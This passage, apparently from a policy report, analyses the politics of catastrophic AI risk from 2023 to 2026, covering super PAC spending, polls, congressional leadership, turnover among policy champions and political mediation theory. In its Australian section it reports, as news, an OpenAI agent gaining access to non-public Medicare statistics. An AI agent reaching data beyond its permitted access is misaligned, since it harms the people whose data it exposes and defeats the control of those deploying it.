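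The network's largest general-election expense was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. Since Public First's Republicans also did badly, the most likely explanation is that the party had a bad year.

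Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Winners with a record on AI

Scott Wiener, who won with Public First's support, appears to be the only new member of Congress to have written a law on catastrophic risk. The other winners Public First supported have worked mostly on different problems.

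Manny Rutinel, who won Colorado's 8th district, sponsored his state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. That gave him experience regulating a hostile industry, but he would be new to questions such as when a model is too dangerous to release.

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in March with help from a Public First super PAC. The PAC spent more than $1.6 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. After the election, Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Such standards could address catastrophic risk, but she did not say they would.

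Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. In November she released an outline of another AI bill with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Few Republicans write bills of this kind with Democrats, so she is valuable to advocates.

In the Senate races, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan campaigned for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, with backing from Guardrails Alliance. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election in Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning of human extinction. So far Ossoff has only spoken about the issue, and he would have to write or push a bill to count as a champion of catastrophic-risk policy.

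More than two dozen House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, the California Democrat George Whitesides, and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that the members plan to help write bills and, after an AI system malfunctions, to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. A caucus is a voluntary group with no power to demand documents or send a bill to the floor, but it could help a newcomer like Wiener find partners in both parties.

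### Candidates who did not follow their funders

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries in the House races, has called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids".

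Other candidates take positions closer to what the donors wanted. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat backed by nearly $600,000, said he had concerns about AI but stressed that federal legislation must preserve innovation and competitiveness.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He may be right about how they will vote in public, but much of what a donor needs happens out of public view. For example, a member who supports guardrails in speeches can still ask for a delay or an exemption in committee.

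### What voters said about AI

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of the voters polled thought AI would do society more harm than good.

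News reports describe the first question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while Lau and colleagues say the question covered AI and data centres together. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also says it covered both, and puts the combined share of "crucial" and "major" answers at 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports a similar national result for "AI data centers" from its own poll. A voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have chosen the same answer.

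Few people chose AI when pollsters made them pick a single issue. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI came last, at 1%, among the factors that drove people's votes.

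These results are compatible with the exit polls, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Cygnal's respondents also listed AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. Regulation is popular but few people vote on it, so politicians can support an AI bill at little risk but have little to gain from spending two years writing one.

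The opposition to data centres is mostly about local harm. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, but about half of those votes were in Ohio, and voters can reject a data centre without having a view on how companies should test their models.

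### What the Democratic majorities can do

By December 1, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Their committee chairs will choose hearing topics and decide which bills get a committee vote. Most can also issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chairs of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees need only consult the senior Republican before issuing one, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

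Altman could decline Senator Hawley's invitation to a hearing in September, but refusing a subpoena would be much riskier. Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so the break-in at Hugging Face may get a fuller public examination than it has so far. Democrats have less power over the administration than over the companies. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that President Trump's counsel has already warned Robert Garcia, who will probably chair the Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

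Other technology investigations will also compete with frontier AI for the chairs' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised investigations, including ones into Nvidia's chip sales, data centres, government surveillance and Musk's companies.

The election has already affected one bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan is rewriting it so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The narrower override would address the main objection to the old bill, but without Obernolte the bill could lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

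Trump can also veto whatever passes, and in the House alone Democrats are up to 31 votes short of an override. Chuck Schumer says his party will act without Republicans if it has to, partly through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Reconciliation could provide more money for the federal testing centre. It is poorly suited to imposing safety duties, because Senate rules let opponents strike out clauses that are not mainly about the budget, and Trump could still veto the bill.

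### The new leaders and the dispute over a select committee

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, and chose Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who ran unopposed, as his deputy. Van Hollen wanted limits on data centres and AI, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, and had backed a joint congressional committee on the subject. Bernie Sanders and El-Sayed supported him. The contest was mainly about other issues, including Schumer's vote to avoid a government shutdown in 2025 and his preference for moderate candidates, so the result is weak evidence of how Senate Democrats view AI.

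Hakeem Jeffries will almost certainly become speaker of the House. In October he declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but in November some incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. A select committee could hire technical staff and consider AI as a whole, whereas the bills of 2026 went to several committees with other priorities. The chairs' case is also reasonable, because select committees often can't send bills to the floor, and existing committees might delay their own work until the new one reported. Schumer's forums in 2023 caused a similar year-long delay.

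New committee chairs will not take office before January 3, 2027. Maria Cantwell, who favours federal standards and audits, has the clearest position on frontier AI of the expected chairs. She would lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which received both the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and Sanders's proposed ban.

Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that AI is one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion. Her committee shares responsibility for the FRONTIER Act. She knows the subject, but in 2024 she and other California Democrats wrote to Governor Newsom opposing SB 1047, so advocates cannot assume she would support a strict duty of care.

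Garcia has concentrated on corruption and the cost of living. But three of the named supporters of the superintelligence ban, Greg Casar, Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari, sit on his committee, which received the House version of that bill. If they keep their seats, they can press him for a hearing on it.

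## Who has left office, who remains and what outlasted them

Twenty-one elected officials and ministers led the push for the British, European and American measures on catastrophic AI risk between 2023 and 2026. In December 2026, 14 of them (67%) still held the post in which they had taken up the issue, and 15 (71%) held some public office. These shares overstate how durable the group is, because ten of the 21 started in 2025 or 2026 and have had little time to leave.

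### The counting rule and the roster

The count covers elected officials and cabinet-level ministers who led work on a measure that existed at least as a published proposal, an order or a public body. This means a bill's main sponsors, the European Parliament's two co-rapporteurs for the AI Act and, for a government measure, the head of government and any deputy or minister who publicly launched or ran it.

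The count leaves out staff, cosponsors who only added their names, governors who signed somebody else's bill, and sponsors of bills on narrower subjects such as hacking by AI agents. Officials count as in the same post if they held it in December 2026, even if they were due to leave within weeks.

| Champion | Office and year they took up the issue | Measure | December 2026 | Reason for change | Successor's stance |
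|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, 2023 | AI Safety Institute, Bletchley summit | Backbench MP | Party lost the 2024 election | Starmer promised a law but introduced none; Burnham wants an international compact |
| Michelle Donelan | UK technology secretary, 2023 | AI Safety Institute, Bletchley summit | Out of office | Lost her seat in 2024 | Kyle promised a law; Kendall stressed sovereignty; Burnham then abolished the post |
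| Alex Sobel | MP, 2026 | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Same post | None | None |
| Joe Biden | US president, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Out of office | Withdrew from the 2024 race | Trump revoked the order |
| Kamala Harris | US vice president, 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Out of office | Lost the 2024 presidential election | Vance warned against rules that "strangle" AI |
| Gina Raimondo | US commerce secretary, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, US AI Safety Institute | Out of office | Administration ended | Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it |
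| Brando Benifei | MEP, 2023 | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Same post | None | None |
| Dragoș Tudorache | MEP, 2023 | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Out of Parliament | Term ended in 2024 | McNamara, now co-chair of Parliament's monitoring group, supports the rules |
| Scott Wiener | California state senator, 2023 | SB 1047, SB 53 | Same post until he joins the US House in January | Promotion | Seat not yet filled |
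| Alex Bores | New York Assembly member, 2025 | RAISE Act | Same post until December 31 | Lost a congressional primary | Unconfirmed |
| Andrew Gounardes | New York state senator, 2025 | RAISE Act | Same post | None | None |
| Mary Edly-Allen, Daniel Didech | Illinois state legislators, 2026 | SB 315 | Same posts | None | None |
| Doug Fiefia | Utah state representative, 2026 | H.B. 286 | Same post until he joins the state Senate in January | Promotion | Unconfirmed |
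| Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | US senators, 2023 | Licensing framework, S. 2938 | Same posts | None | None |
| Mitt Romney | US senator, 2023 | Bill for an AI Safety Review Office | Out of office | Retired in January 2025 | No sign that his successor took up the bill |
| Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | US senator and representative, 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Same posts | None | None |
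| Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | US representatives, 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Same posts | None | None |

Of the 11 people who took up the issue in 2023, only four (36%) were still in the same post three years later, and five (45%) held any public office. All ten who started later were still in the same post. The overall figure of 67% therefore mostly reflects how many new champions arrived in 2025 and 2026.

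The share will fall to at most 11 of the 21 (52%) by early January 2027, when Wiener, Bores and Fiefia will all have left their posts. But Wiener and Fiefia are moving to higher office, so their departures may increase the group's influence.

None of the five champions who held executive office still has the same post, while 14 of the 16 legislators do. Sunak is the only one of the five who still holds any public office.

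Other defensible rules for whom to count would somewhat change the share still in the same post. Peter Kyle promised a British bill that he never published, and Thierry Breton backed binding rules for foundation models as the EU commissioner responsible. Neither still holds the post he held then, so adding them would lower the share to 14 of 23, or 61%. Adding Romney's four cosponsors (Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan), who are all still in the Senate, would raise it to 18 of 25, or 72%.

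Counting the champions still in office can overstate how much support remains, because the count includes any who have lost interest or turned to more urgent work. None of those four senators, for example, appears to have reintroduced Romney's bill.

### Whether AI champions leave more often than other politicians

British ministers tend to last about two years in a post. If the risk of leaving were constant, fewer than one in five would still be in the same post after three and a half years, so it would have been surprising if Sunak and Donelan had both lasted until the end of 2026. Technology secretaries changed even more often. Donelan held the post for about 17 months, Kyle for 14 and Liz Kendall for 10, and then Andy Burnham abolished it.

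The European Parliament also replaces many of its members at each election. Slightly more than half of the members seated in July 2024 were newcomers. One of the two co-rapporteurs left and the other stayed, which is in line with ordinary turnover and doesn't need to be explained by their work on AI.

Turnover in the US Congress is lower. After the 2024 elections, about one in eight senators and one in seven House members were new. Of the three senators on the roster who were active in 2023, only Romney left. If each had a one-in-eight chance of leaving, there was still a 33% chance that at least one would. The House members on the roster introduced their bills only in 2026, so it is too early to judge turnover there.

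State legislators are the only group of champions whose turnover looks unusual. Three of the six are leaving within one election cycle, compared with perhaps a fifth to a quarter of state legislators in a typical cycle. But all three ran for higher office, and two of them won. Ambitious legislators may be more likely both to take on a new subject and to move on quickly.

On this evidence, champions of AI risk policy do not leave office more often than comparable officials, though they have often held jobs with high turnover. None of the seven who had left their posts by December 2026 seems to have left because of their work on AI, and that explanation is doubtful even for Bores.

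This sample is too small to show a moderate difference in either direction, since each person shifts the total by almost five percentage points. It is also hand-picked, and it leaves out any official who planned a bill but lost office before publishing it, which makes champions look more durable than they are. On the other hand, dramatic defeats attract attention, so the list may include Bores but miss a quieter legislator who kept his seat after his bill stalled.

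### Ed Husic and Australia's mandatory guardrails

Outside the three jurisdictions, Ed Husic was Australia's minister for industry and science from June 2022 to May 2025. He attended the Bletchley summit and concluded that governments could no longer let technology develop without intervening. In September 2024 he proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024).

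In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic said that companies developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings would have to assess their risks, test their systems and make sure a person could take over at any moment. His simplest example of a high-risk use was hiring software. He is not on the roster because most of the proposal was about everyday harms, although he did discuss a "kill switch" for AI that behaved unexpectedly.

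Husic had not decided on the legal form. The government might amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a separate AI act, and it planned to choose after four weeks of consultation. The government had still not produced a law when he lost his job eight months later.

Husic lost the industry portfolio just after his party had won an election by a wide margin. Information Age's *Husic loses industry portfolio in Albanese's Cabinet* attributes his removal to bargaining among the Labor Party's factions. Johnston's *Axed minister's angry response to 'factional assassin'* reports that Husic blamed Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and thought that speaking out about the war in Gaza may have counted against him. Nothing suggests that AI played a part in his removal.

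His successor, Tim Ayres, said in 2025 that the government would take its time over AI regulation (Startup Daily, 2025). That December the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails (IAPP, *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that this gave business what it wanted. Existing regulators would deal with harms in their own fields, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*).

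Supporters of this approach argued that regulators already knew their sectors and had powers to act. Its weakness became obvious in 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained access on June 18 to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The same article quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

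On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for mandatory safety and security rules and a dedicated regulator. Companies would face significant penalties for breaking the rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Marles, whom Husic had blamed for his removal, took part in the announcement.

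A security breach led different ministers to propose binding rules again 18 months after Husic left. Their plan is closer to frontier AI policy than his was, because it targets the companies that build the models and requires outside checks, but it was still only a plan in November. Husic's departure probably delayed binding rules somewhat, though the government might well have paused the guardrails even if he had stayed, because its priorities had moved toward investment.

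### What lasts after a champion leaves

Statutes have lasted best so far. The AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois were all still on the books in December 2026. The EU's rules for the most capable models had barely changed, though Tudorache had left Parliament more than two years earlier. Wiener's and Bores's bills need no further vote to remain law if the two leave their legislatures.

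None of the three state laws had been in force for a year by December 2026, and Congress could still override their main provisions. The EU has also delayed its statute's rules for high-risk systems.

Public agencies have also survived, but in very different condition. Burnham dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026 and merged most of it into the business department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). The article also reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, called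 the reorganisation "a big mistake".

An agency can therefore keep its name and budget and still lose people who are hard to replace. Britain's institute may also have gained from moving closer to the prime minister, who took up its staff's warning that November. Its American counterpart survived but was much weaker. Neither is established by statute, so each depends on whether the people now in power find it useful.

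Of the measures that took effect, Biden's executive order depended most on one person staying in power. It lasted 448 days, and its reporting duty ended with his term.

The summit series has gone on without Sunak, but no later host has had to keep catastrophic risk at the top of the programme.

A bill in Congress lasts two years at most, so it needs a sponsor who will reintroduce it. A failed bill can still provide text for a later one, as SB 1047 did for SB 53. A promise without a text gives later legislators less to work with, and Kyle's successors could drop the bill he had promised without having to vote against it, just as Ayres could set aside Husic's guardrails.

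Legal form makes some difference by itself, since Trump could revoke Biden's executive order but not California's law. But it may not explain all of this. A statute needs a majority, so a policy that becomes one probably had broader support to begin with, and that support would help protect it in any form. The comparison also includes only one executive order and one summit series.

### What outsiders lose when an ally leaves

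People outside government also lose access when an ally leaves office. The best evidence comes from commercial lobbying. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staff when the politician they once worked for left office.

American lobbying firms have to report what each client pays them and which lobbyists work for that client. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues matched these reports, in six-month periods from 1998 to 2008, with records of who had worked for whom in Congress. They could then compare a lobbyist's revenue before and after a former employer left Congress, and compare that change with the change for lobbyists whose former employers stayed. They tracked the same lobbyist over time because people who once worked for a senator may simply be better lobbyists. The comparison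 also accounted for how each party was doing in each chamber.

When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked in that senator's office fell by 24%. For a typical one, with contracts worth $760,000 a year, that comes to about $182,000. Revenue had not been falling before the senator left. It dropped in the first six months afterward and was still about 20% lower three years later. When a House member left, the estimated drop was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero.

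The drop depended heavily on which committees the politician had sat on. It was 36% if the senator had been on the Finance Committee, 31% for the Appropriations Committee, and 35% for House members on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. There was no detectable loss when the politician had sat on none of the main money committees. This suggests that clients were paying for access to somebody who could affect their business, since the lobbyist knew just as much about Congress the day after the senator left.

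There are several reasons not to apply the 24% figure directly to AI advocates. Revenue measures what clients will pay for, and the study has no direct evidence that clients got better laws. Former staff also have an unusually close tie to one politician, while an advocate may know a dozen legislators slightly. The data are also American and end in 2008.

The comparison could also understate the loss, because a commercial lobbyist loses a contact, but advocates who lose a champion also lose the person who was working on the bill, as happened with Romney's bill.

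The study's general pattern carries over best. Access to a person disappears quickly and does not return by itself, and losing a powerful ally does much more damage than losing a sympathetic one with no control over the relevant decisions. The study is also a little encouraging, because the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue on average, so most of what they offered clients did not depend on one senator.

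The same reasoning applies to companies that hire former officials. Sunak joined Microsoft and Anthropic as an adviser more than a year after his party lost power, when few of his former colleagues could make government decisions. If former politicians resemble former staff in this respect, his contacts were already worth less than in 2024.

### Why allies who leave together are a larger risk

Suppose a measure has three champions, each with a 40% chance of leaving office before the measure is secure. If their exits are independent, there is a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that all three leave and a 93.6% chance that at least one stays.

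Now suppose all three are ministers in the same government and leave only if it falls. Each still has a 40% chance of leaving, and on average 1.8 still remain. But because they stay or leave together, the chance that at least one remains is only 60%, the same as with one champion.

Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an election defeat removes all three champions, and that if it doesn't happen, each has a separate 20% chance of leaving for personal reasons. Each person's total chance of leaving is again 40% (25% plus 20% of the remaining 75%). At least one champion stays about 74% of the time, so even a moderate shared risk removes much of the protection that having three champions seems to give.

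Seven of the 21 people on the roster had left their posts by December 2026, five of them because of two elections. The British election of July 2024 removed Sunak and Donelan, and the American election that November ended Biden, Harris and Raimondo's time in office. All five were in office during the Bletchley summit, but they belonged to only two governments, both of which had to face voters within about a year.

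When a policy's champions in a legislature all belong to one party, they face a milder version of the same problem. Legislators usually keep their seats when their party loses its majority, but on the same day they all lose the power to call hearings and schedule votes. The Democratic sponsors in Congress all gain that power in January 2027 and could lose it together two years later.

Hawley and Blumenthal belong to different parties, so when one loses a chairmanship to a change of Senate majority, the other may gain one. Blumenthal chaired their hearings in 2023, and Hawley chaired one in 2026, after the Senate had changed hands. This protects their access to hearings better than if their chances of becoming chair were unrelated, but their bill has not yet received a vote.

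Ministers can lose their posts even when their party stays in power. Labour kept its majority when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, but Burnham removed both ministers who had held the technology post under Starmer. Husic lost his job a few days after his party won in a landslide. Kanishka Narayan survived the British reshuffle and gained a seat in cabinet, but the AI risks he named that week, in a post quoted in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, were "for jobs, for the pace of change".

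## How well political mediation theory fits the cases, and what it advises advocates

A single election can remove most of a policy's allies, so advocates need to know how to get lasting results while those allies are in office. According to political mediation theory, the right approach depends on who holds power. The theory fits the events of 2023 to 2026 moderately well. It explains the actions of the governors and legislative leaders who decided whether bills became law better than those of the officials who wrote the bills. Its advice about elections has the least evidence.

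### Whether AI safety advocacy is a movement

Amenta and colleagues built the theory on groups that lack political power and mobilise ordinary citizens, and they exclude business lobbies. Much AI safety advocacy fits that description badly, because experts lead it and a few wealthy donors fund it. Anthropic, which could gain commercially from stricter rules, is the largest known donor to Public First, and ControlAI won over British parliamentarians mostly in private briefings. If AI safety advocacy is really a well-connected lobby, advocates may learn little from research on pensioners' clubs.

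On the other hand, the definition covers lobbying as well as marches, and includes established organisations. Some of the groups involved, such as Encode Justice, began by organising young people. Ordinary citizens have also mobilised against data centres, and Chow writes that their anger helped Democrats win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). But most of those voters were worried about electricity bills and their surroundings, so catastrophic-risk advocates cannot count them as members.

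The theory's account of officials applies to AI, because a governor weighs the downsides of signing a bill no matter who is asking for it. Its account of where a movement gets its power applies less well, because Amenta and colleagues argue that electoral action works largely by showing that many voters care strongly about an issue, and a large cheque from one donor does not show that.

Some evidence suggests that money is a poor substitute for members and allies. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) studied the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995. He compared their activity each year with changes in policy the following year, measured mainly by government spending and nuclear energy production. Neither campaign donations by sympathetic political committees nor membership growth had a detectable effect on policy, although politicians made more supportive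 statements as membership grew. ControlAI's signatures are also supportive statements, so Giugni's result is a reason not to mistake them for progress toward a law.

### Verdicts on the five expectations

| Expectation | Verdict | Cases that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild advocacy works where officials are friendly | Supported in Illinois, contradicted in Britain | SB 315; Labour's unpublished bill |
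| Hostile contexts require electoral pressure | Contradicted in the EU, untested in the United States | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Officials act when the issue serves their goals | Supported for gatekeepers, doubtful for champions | Newsom; Wiener and Fiefia |
| Large change needs several favourable conditions at once | Supported, but mostly by failures | The federal bills of 2025 and 2026 |
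| Gains in law or agencies outlast gains that rest on a person | Supported over a short period | Biden's order, the AI Act and the state laws |

Events in Illinois fit the theory. Advocates supplied text and testimony to legislators who wanted a law, and nobody had to threaten them. *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* (2006) found the same pattern in California's Townsend pension movement, where limited protest was enough in favourable circumstances but more assertive action was needed in less favourable ones.

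Britain fits the theory less well. Labour took office with a written promise and a capable institute, but two years of polite briefings produced no government bill. A defender could say that Labour stopped being friendly once it needed good relations with President Trump. That may well be true, but if a government counts as friendly only when it acts, the theory's expectation about friendly governments can't be tested.

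France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models and then accepted them, though no minister's seat was at risk. This contradicts the narrow claim that a hostile context requires electoral pressure. It is compatible with the broader claim that such a context requires assertiveness, because Parliament's negotiators could hold up the AI Act, which the governments wanted. In the United States, nobody has yet made a gatekeeper fear for his seat over catastrophic risk. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint, who both lost, but neither man decided which AI bills came to a vote.

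Gavin Newsom's behaviour fits the third expectation closely. He vetoed a bill that was costly to his state's industry and signed a less costly one that let him stand up to Trump. An observer could have identified both motives beforehand. The champions' behaviour is harder to predict. Scott Wiener persisted in 2024 despite Nancy Pelosi's opposition and no visible demand from voters, and Doug Fiefia kept defending his bill after the White House had called it unfixable. Both later won elections, but neither could have counted on that. Conviction seems a better explanation, but if it counts as a goal, the expectation becomes almost untestable.

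By the autumn of 2026, advocates of a federal law had perhaps three of the theory's six conditions for large change: an issue on the agenda, credible claims and favourable polls. They lacked a favourable partisan context, a large membership and a proven ability to punish opponents. No law followed, but this supports the theory's expectation only weakly, because most bills fail anyway. A federal licensing law signed by Trump in 2027 would be strong evidence against it.

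Giugni's results also favour combining protest with other conditions. Protest alone had no detectable effect on policy. When it coincided with political allies and favourable public opinion, environmental spending rose and nuclear production fell, but the peace movement still achieved nothing measurable. Of the 25 tests of such combinations he reports, six were statistically significant at the loosest threshold he used, one of them in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce two or three. He had at most 20 yearly observations for each test and did not control for other causes, so his findings suggest a pattern but do not establish it.

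The clearest contrast, between Biden's revoked order and the statutes still in force, supports the fifth expectation. But the oldest of those statutes took effect only in August 2024. The American testing centre also shows that an agency can outlast its founders and still become much weaker.

### Rival explanations

Public opinion could explain both the advocacy and the laws. Giugni cites the sociologist Paul Burstein's argument that the apparent effect of protest shrinks or disappears once researchers account for what the public wants. *Age for Leisure* accounted for public opinion and still found that the pension movement had influence, but that movement involved millions of people. In national polls, supporters of both parties favour AI regulation, so opinion does not easily explain why Illinois passed a bill and Utah did not. To separate the effect of opinion from that of advocacy, researchers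 would need polls from each state before its bill came up and a measure of how active advocates were there.

Alarming incidents explain some of the timing. Trump's accord, Andy Burnham's change of mind and Australia's new plan all followed the break-ins of 2026. But the EU, California and New York had already passed their laws, and the Illinois legislature had voted in May. The incidents also did not lead to a federal law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the midterms was nearly gone.

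Governments also reacted differently to much the same news. Trump chose voluntary promises, Burnham chose an international compact, and Anthony Albanese chose mandatory rules. Political mediation theory predicts such differences, though an attack on Australia's health insurer gave Albanese an extra reason to act. The best evidence would come from an incident that did equal damage in two countries with different governments.

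The most serious rival to mediation theory is probably the idea that legislators can pass whatever the leading companies will tolerate. Anthropic supported the laws that passed in California and Illinois, and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. Bills that would have let a court judge a company's precautions did not get past the governors of California and New York. These outcomes fit this idea at least as well as they fit mediation.

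But companies do not always get their way. The EU's rules passed despite resistance from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. That group does not represent every frontier developer, so the case is suggestive at most. A law that could block a model's release, passed over the joint opposition of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would count heavily against the company explanation. It would also help to know when companies decided to endorse the milder bills. If a company supports a bill because it expects to lose, its support is a response to political pressure and therefore a result of mediation.

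The political scientist John Kingdon offered another account, in which a "policy entrepreneur" invests time and reputation in a proposal and waits for a moment when the problem, the solution and the political mood come together. Wiener fits this description well. But the same governor vetoed one of his bills and signed another, so Wiener's skill cannot explain the difference. His move to Congress is a crude test of the two accounts. If the individual matters most, federal bills should start to advance after he arrives, even with Trump in office. If mediation matters more, he will probably achieve little beyond hearings and small clauses until the context changes.

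Amenta and colleagues suggest a way to settle such questions case by case. A historian who claims that a movement had influence has to show that it changed leaders' plans, the text of a proposal, the votes of key legislators or the way officials carried out the law. In Illinois, the Secure AI Project can point to changes in the text. Advocates have no comparable evidence of changed votes in any of the nine cases.

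### With a friendly government

Expertise is most useful here, because the officials already want to act and need help with the wording. Advocates could start with the California, New York and Illinois laws, which define an incident too narrowly. Wording from the Utah bill or the FRONTIER Act would largely fix this. According to the review by Amenta and colleagues, campaigns to let American women serve on juries succeeded where they defined a serious problem, gave a clear rationale and offered concrete evidence for the remedy. The Hugging Face break-in provides such evidence for a broader definition.

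Advocates will have more states in which to try this in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships. Party control removes one common obstacle, but it does not guarantee interest in catastrophic risk, as both Newsom and Kathy Hochul showed.

Britain's experience suggests that advocates should ask for a published bill and a date within the government's first year. A minister who believes in the policy can easily agree to this. If the minister refuses or misses the date, advocates learn that the government is less supportive than it sounded, and they can become more assertive while it still has time to legislate. Electoral pressure before that point would probably annoy allies without gaining anything.

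Advocates should also seek a statute early, and the same law should give any new agency its powers and funding. The agency can then help sustain the policy. Amenta and colleagues cite the federal commission that enforces laws against job discrimination, which brought the civil rights movement extra resources and legitimacy.

Popular support can also help protect a law. New America's *When Social Movements Write Policy* argues that policies won by movements have enthusiastic supporters who can sustain them when politics changes. Its examples, climate policy and student loan forgiveness, are now less encouraging. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's main loan plan in 2023, and Congress cut back his climate subsidies in 2025.

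A law against catastrophic risk also pays no one a regular benefit, so it has no recipients to defend it. The auditors that Illinois will require companies to hire may provide some of that support. They would have a clear interest in keeping audits compulsory, but less interest in making them strict.

### With a divided government

Democrats will need Republican votes in the new Congress, so advocates should recruit Republicans while they can still change a bill's text and claim some of the credit. *Friends or Foes* suggests looking for sponsors near the middle of the chamber, who may not be the people most worried about AI.

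Such recruits usually want something in return. In their June draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered Republicans and the industry a three-year freeze on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Advocates would be sensible to accept preemption only where the federal duty is at least as strict as the state one and takes effect on the same day.

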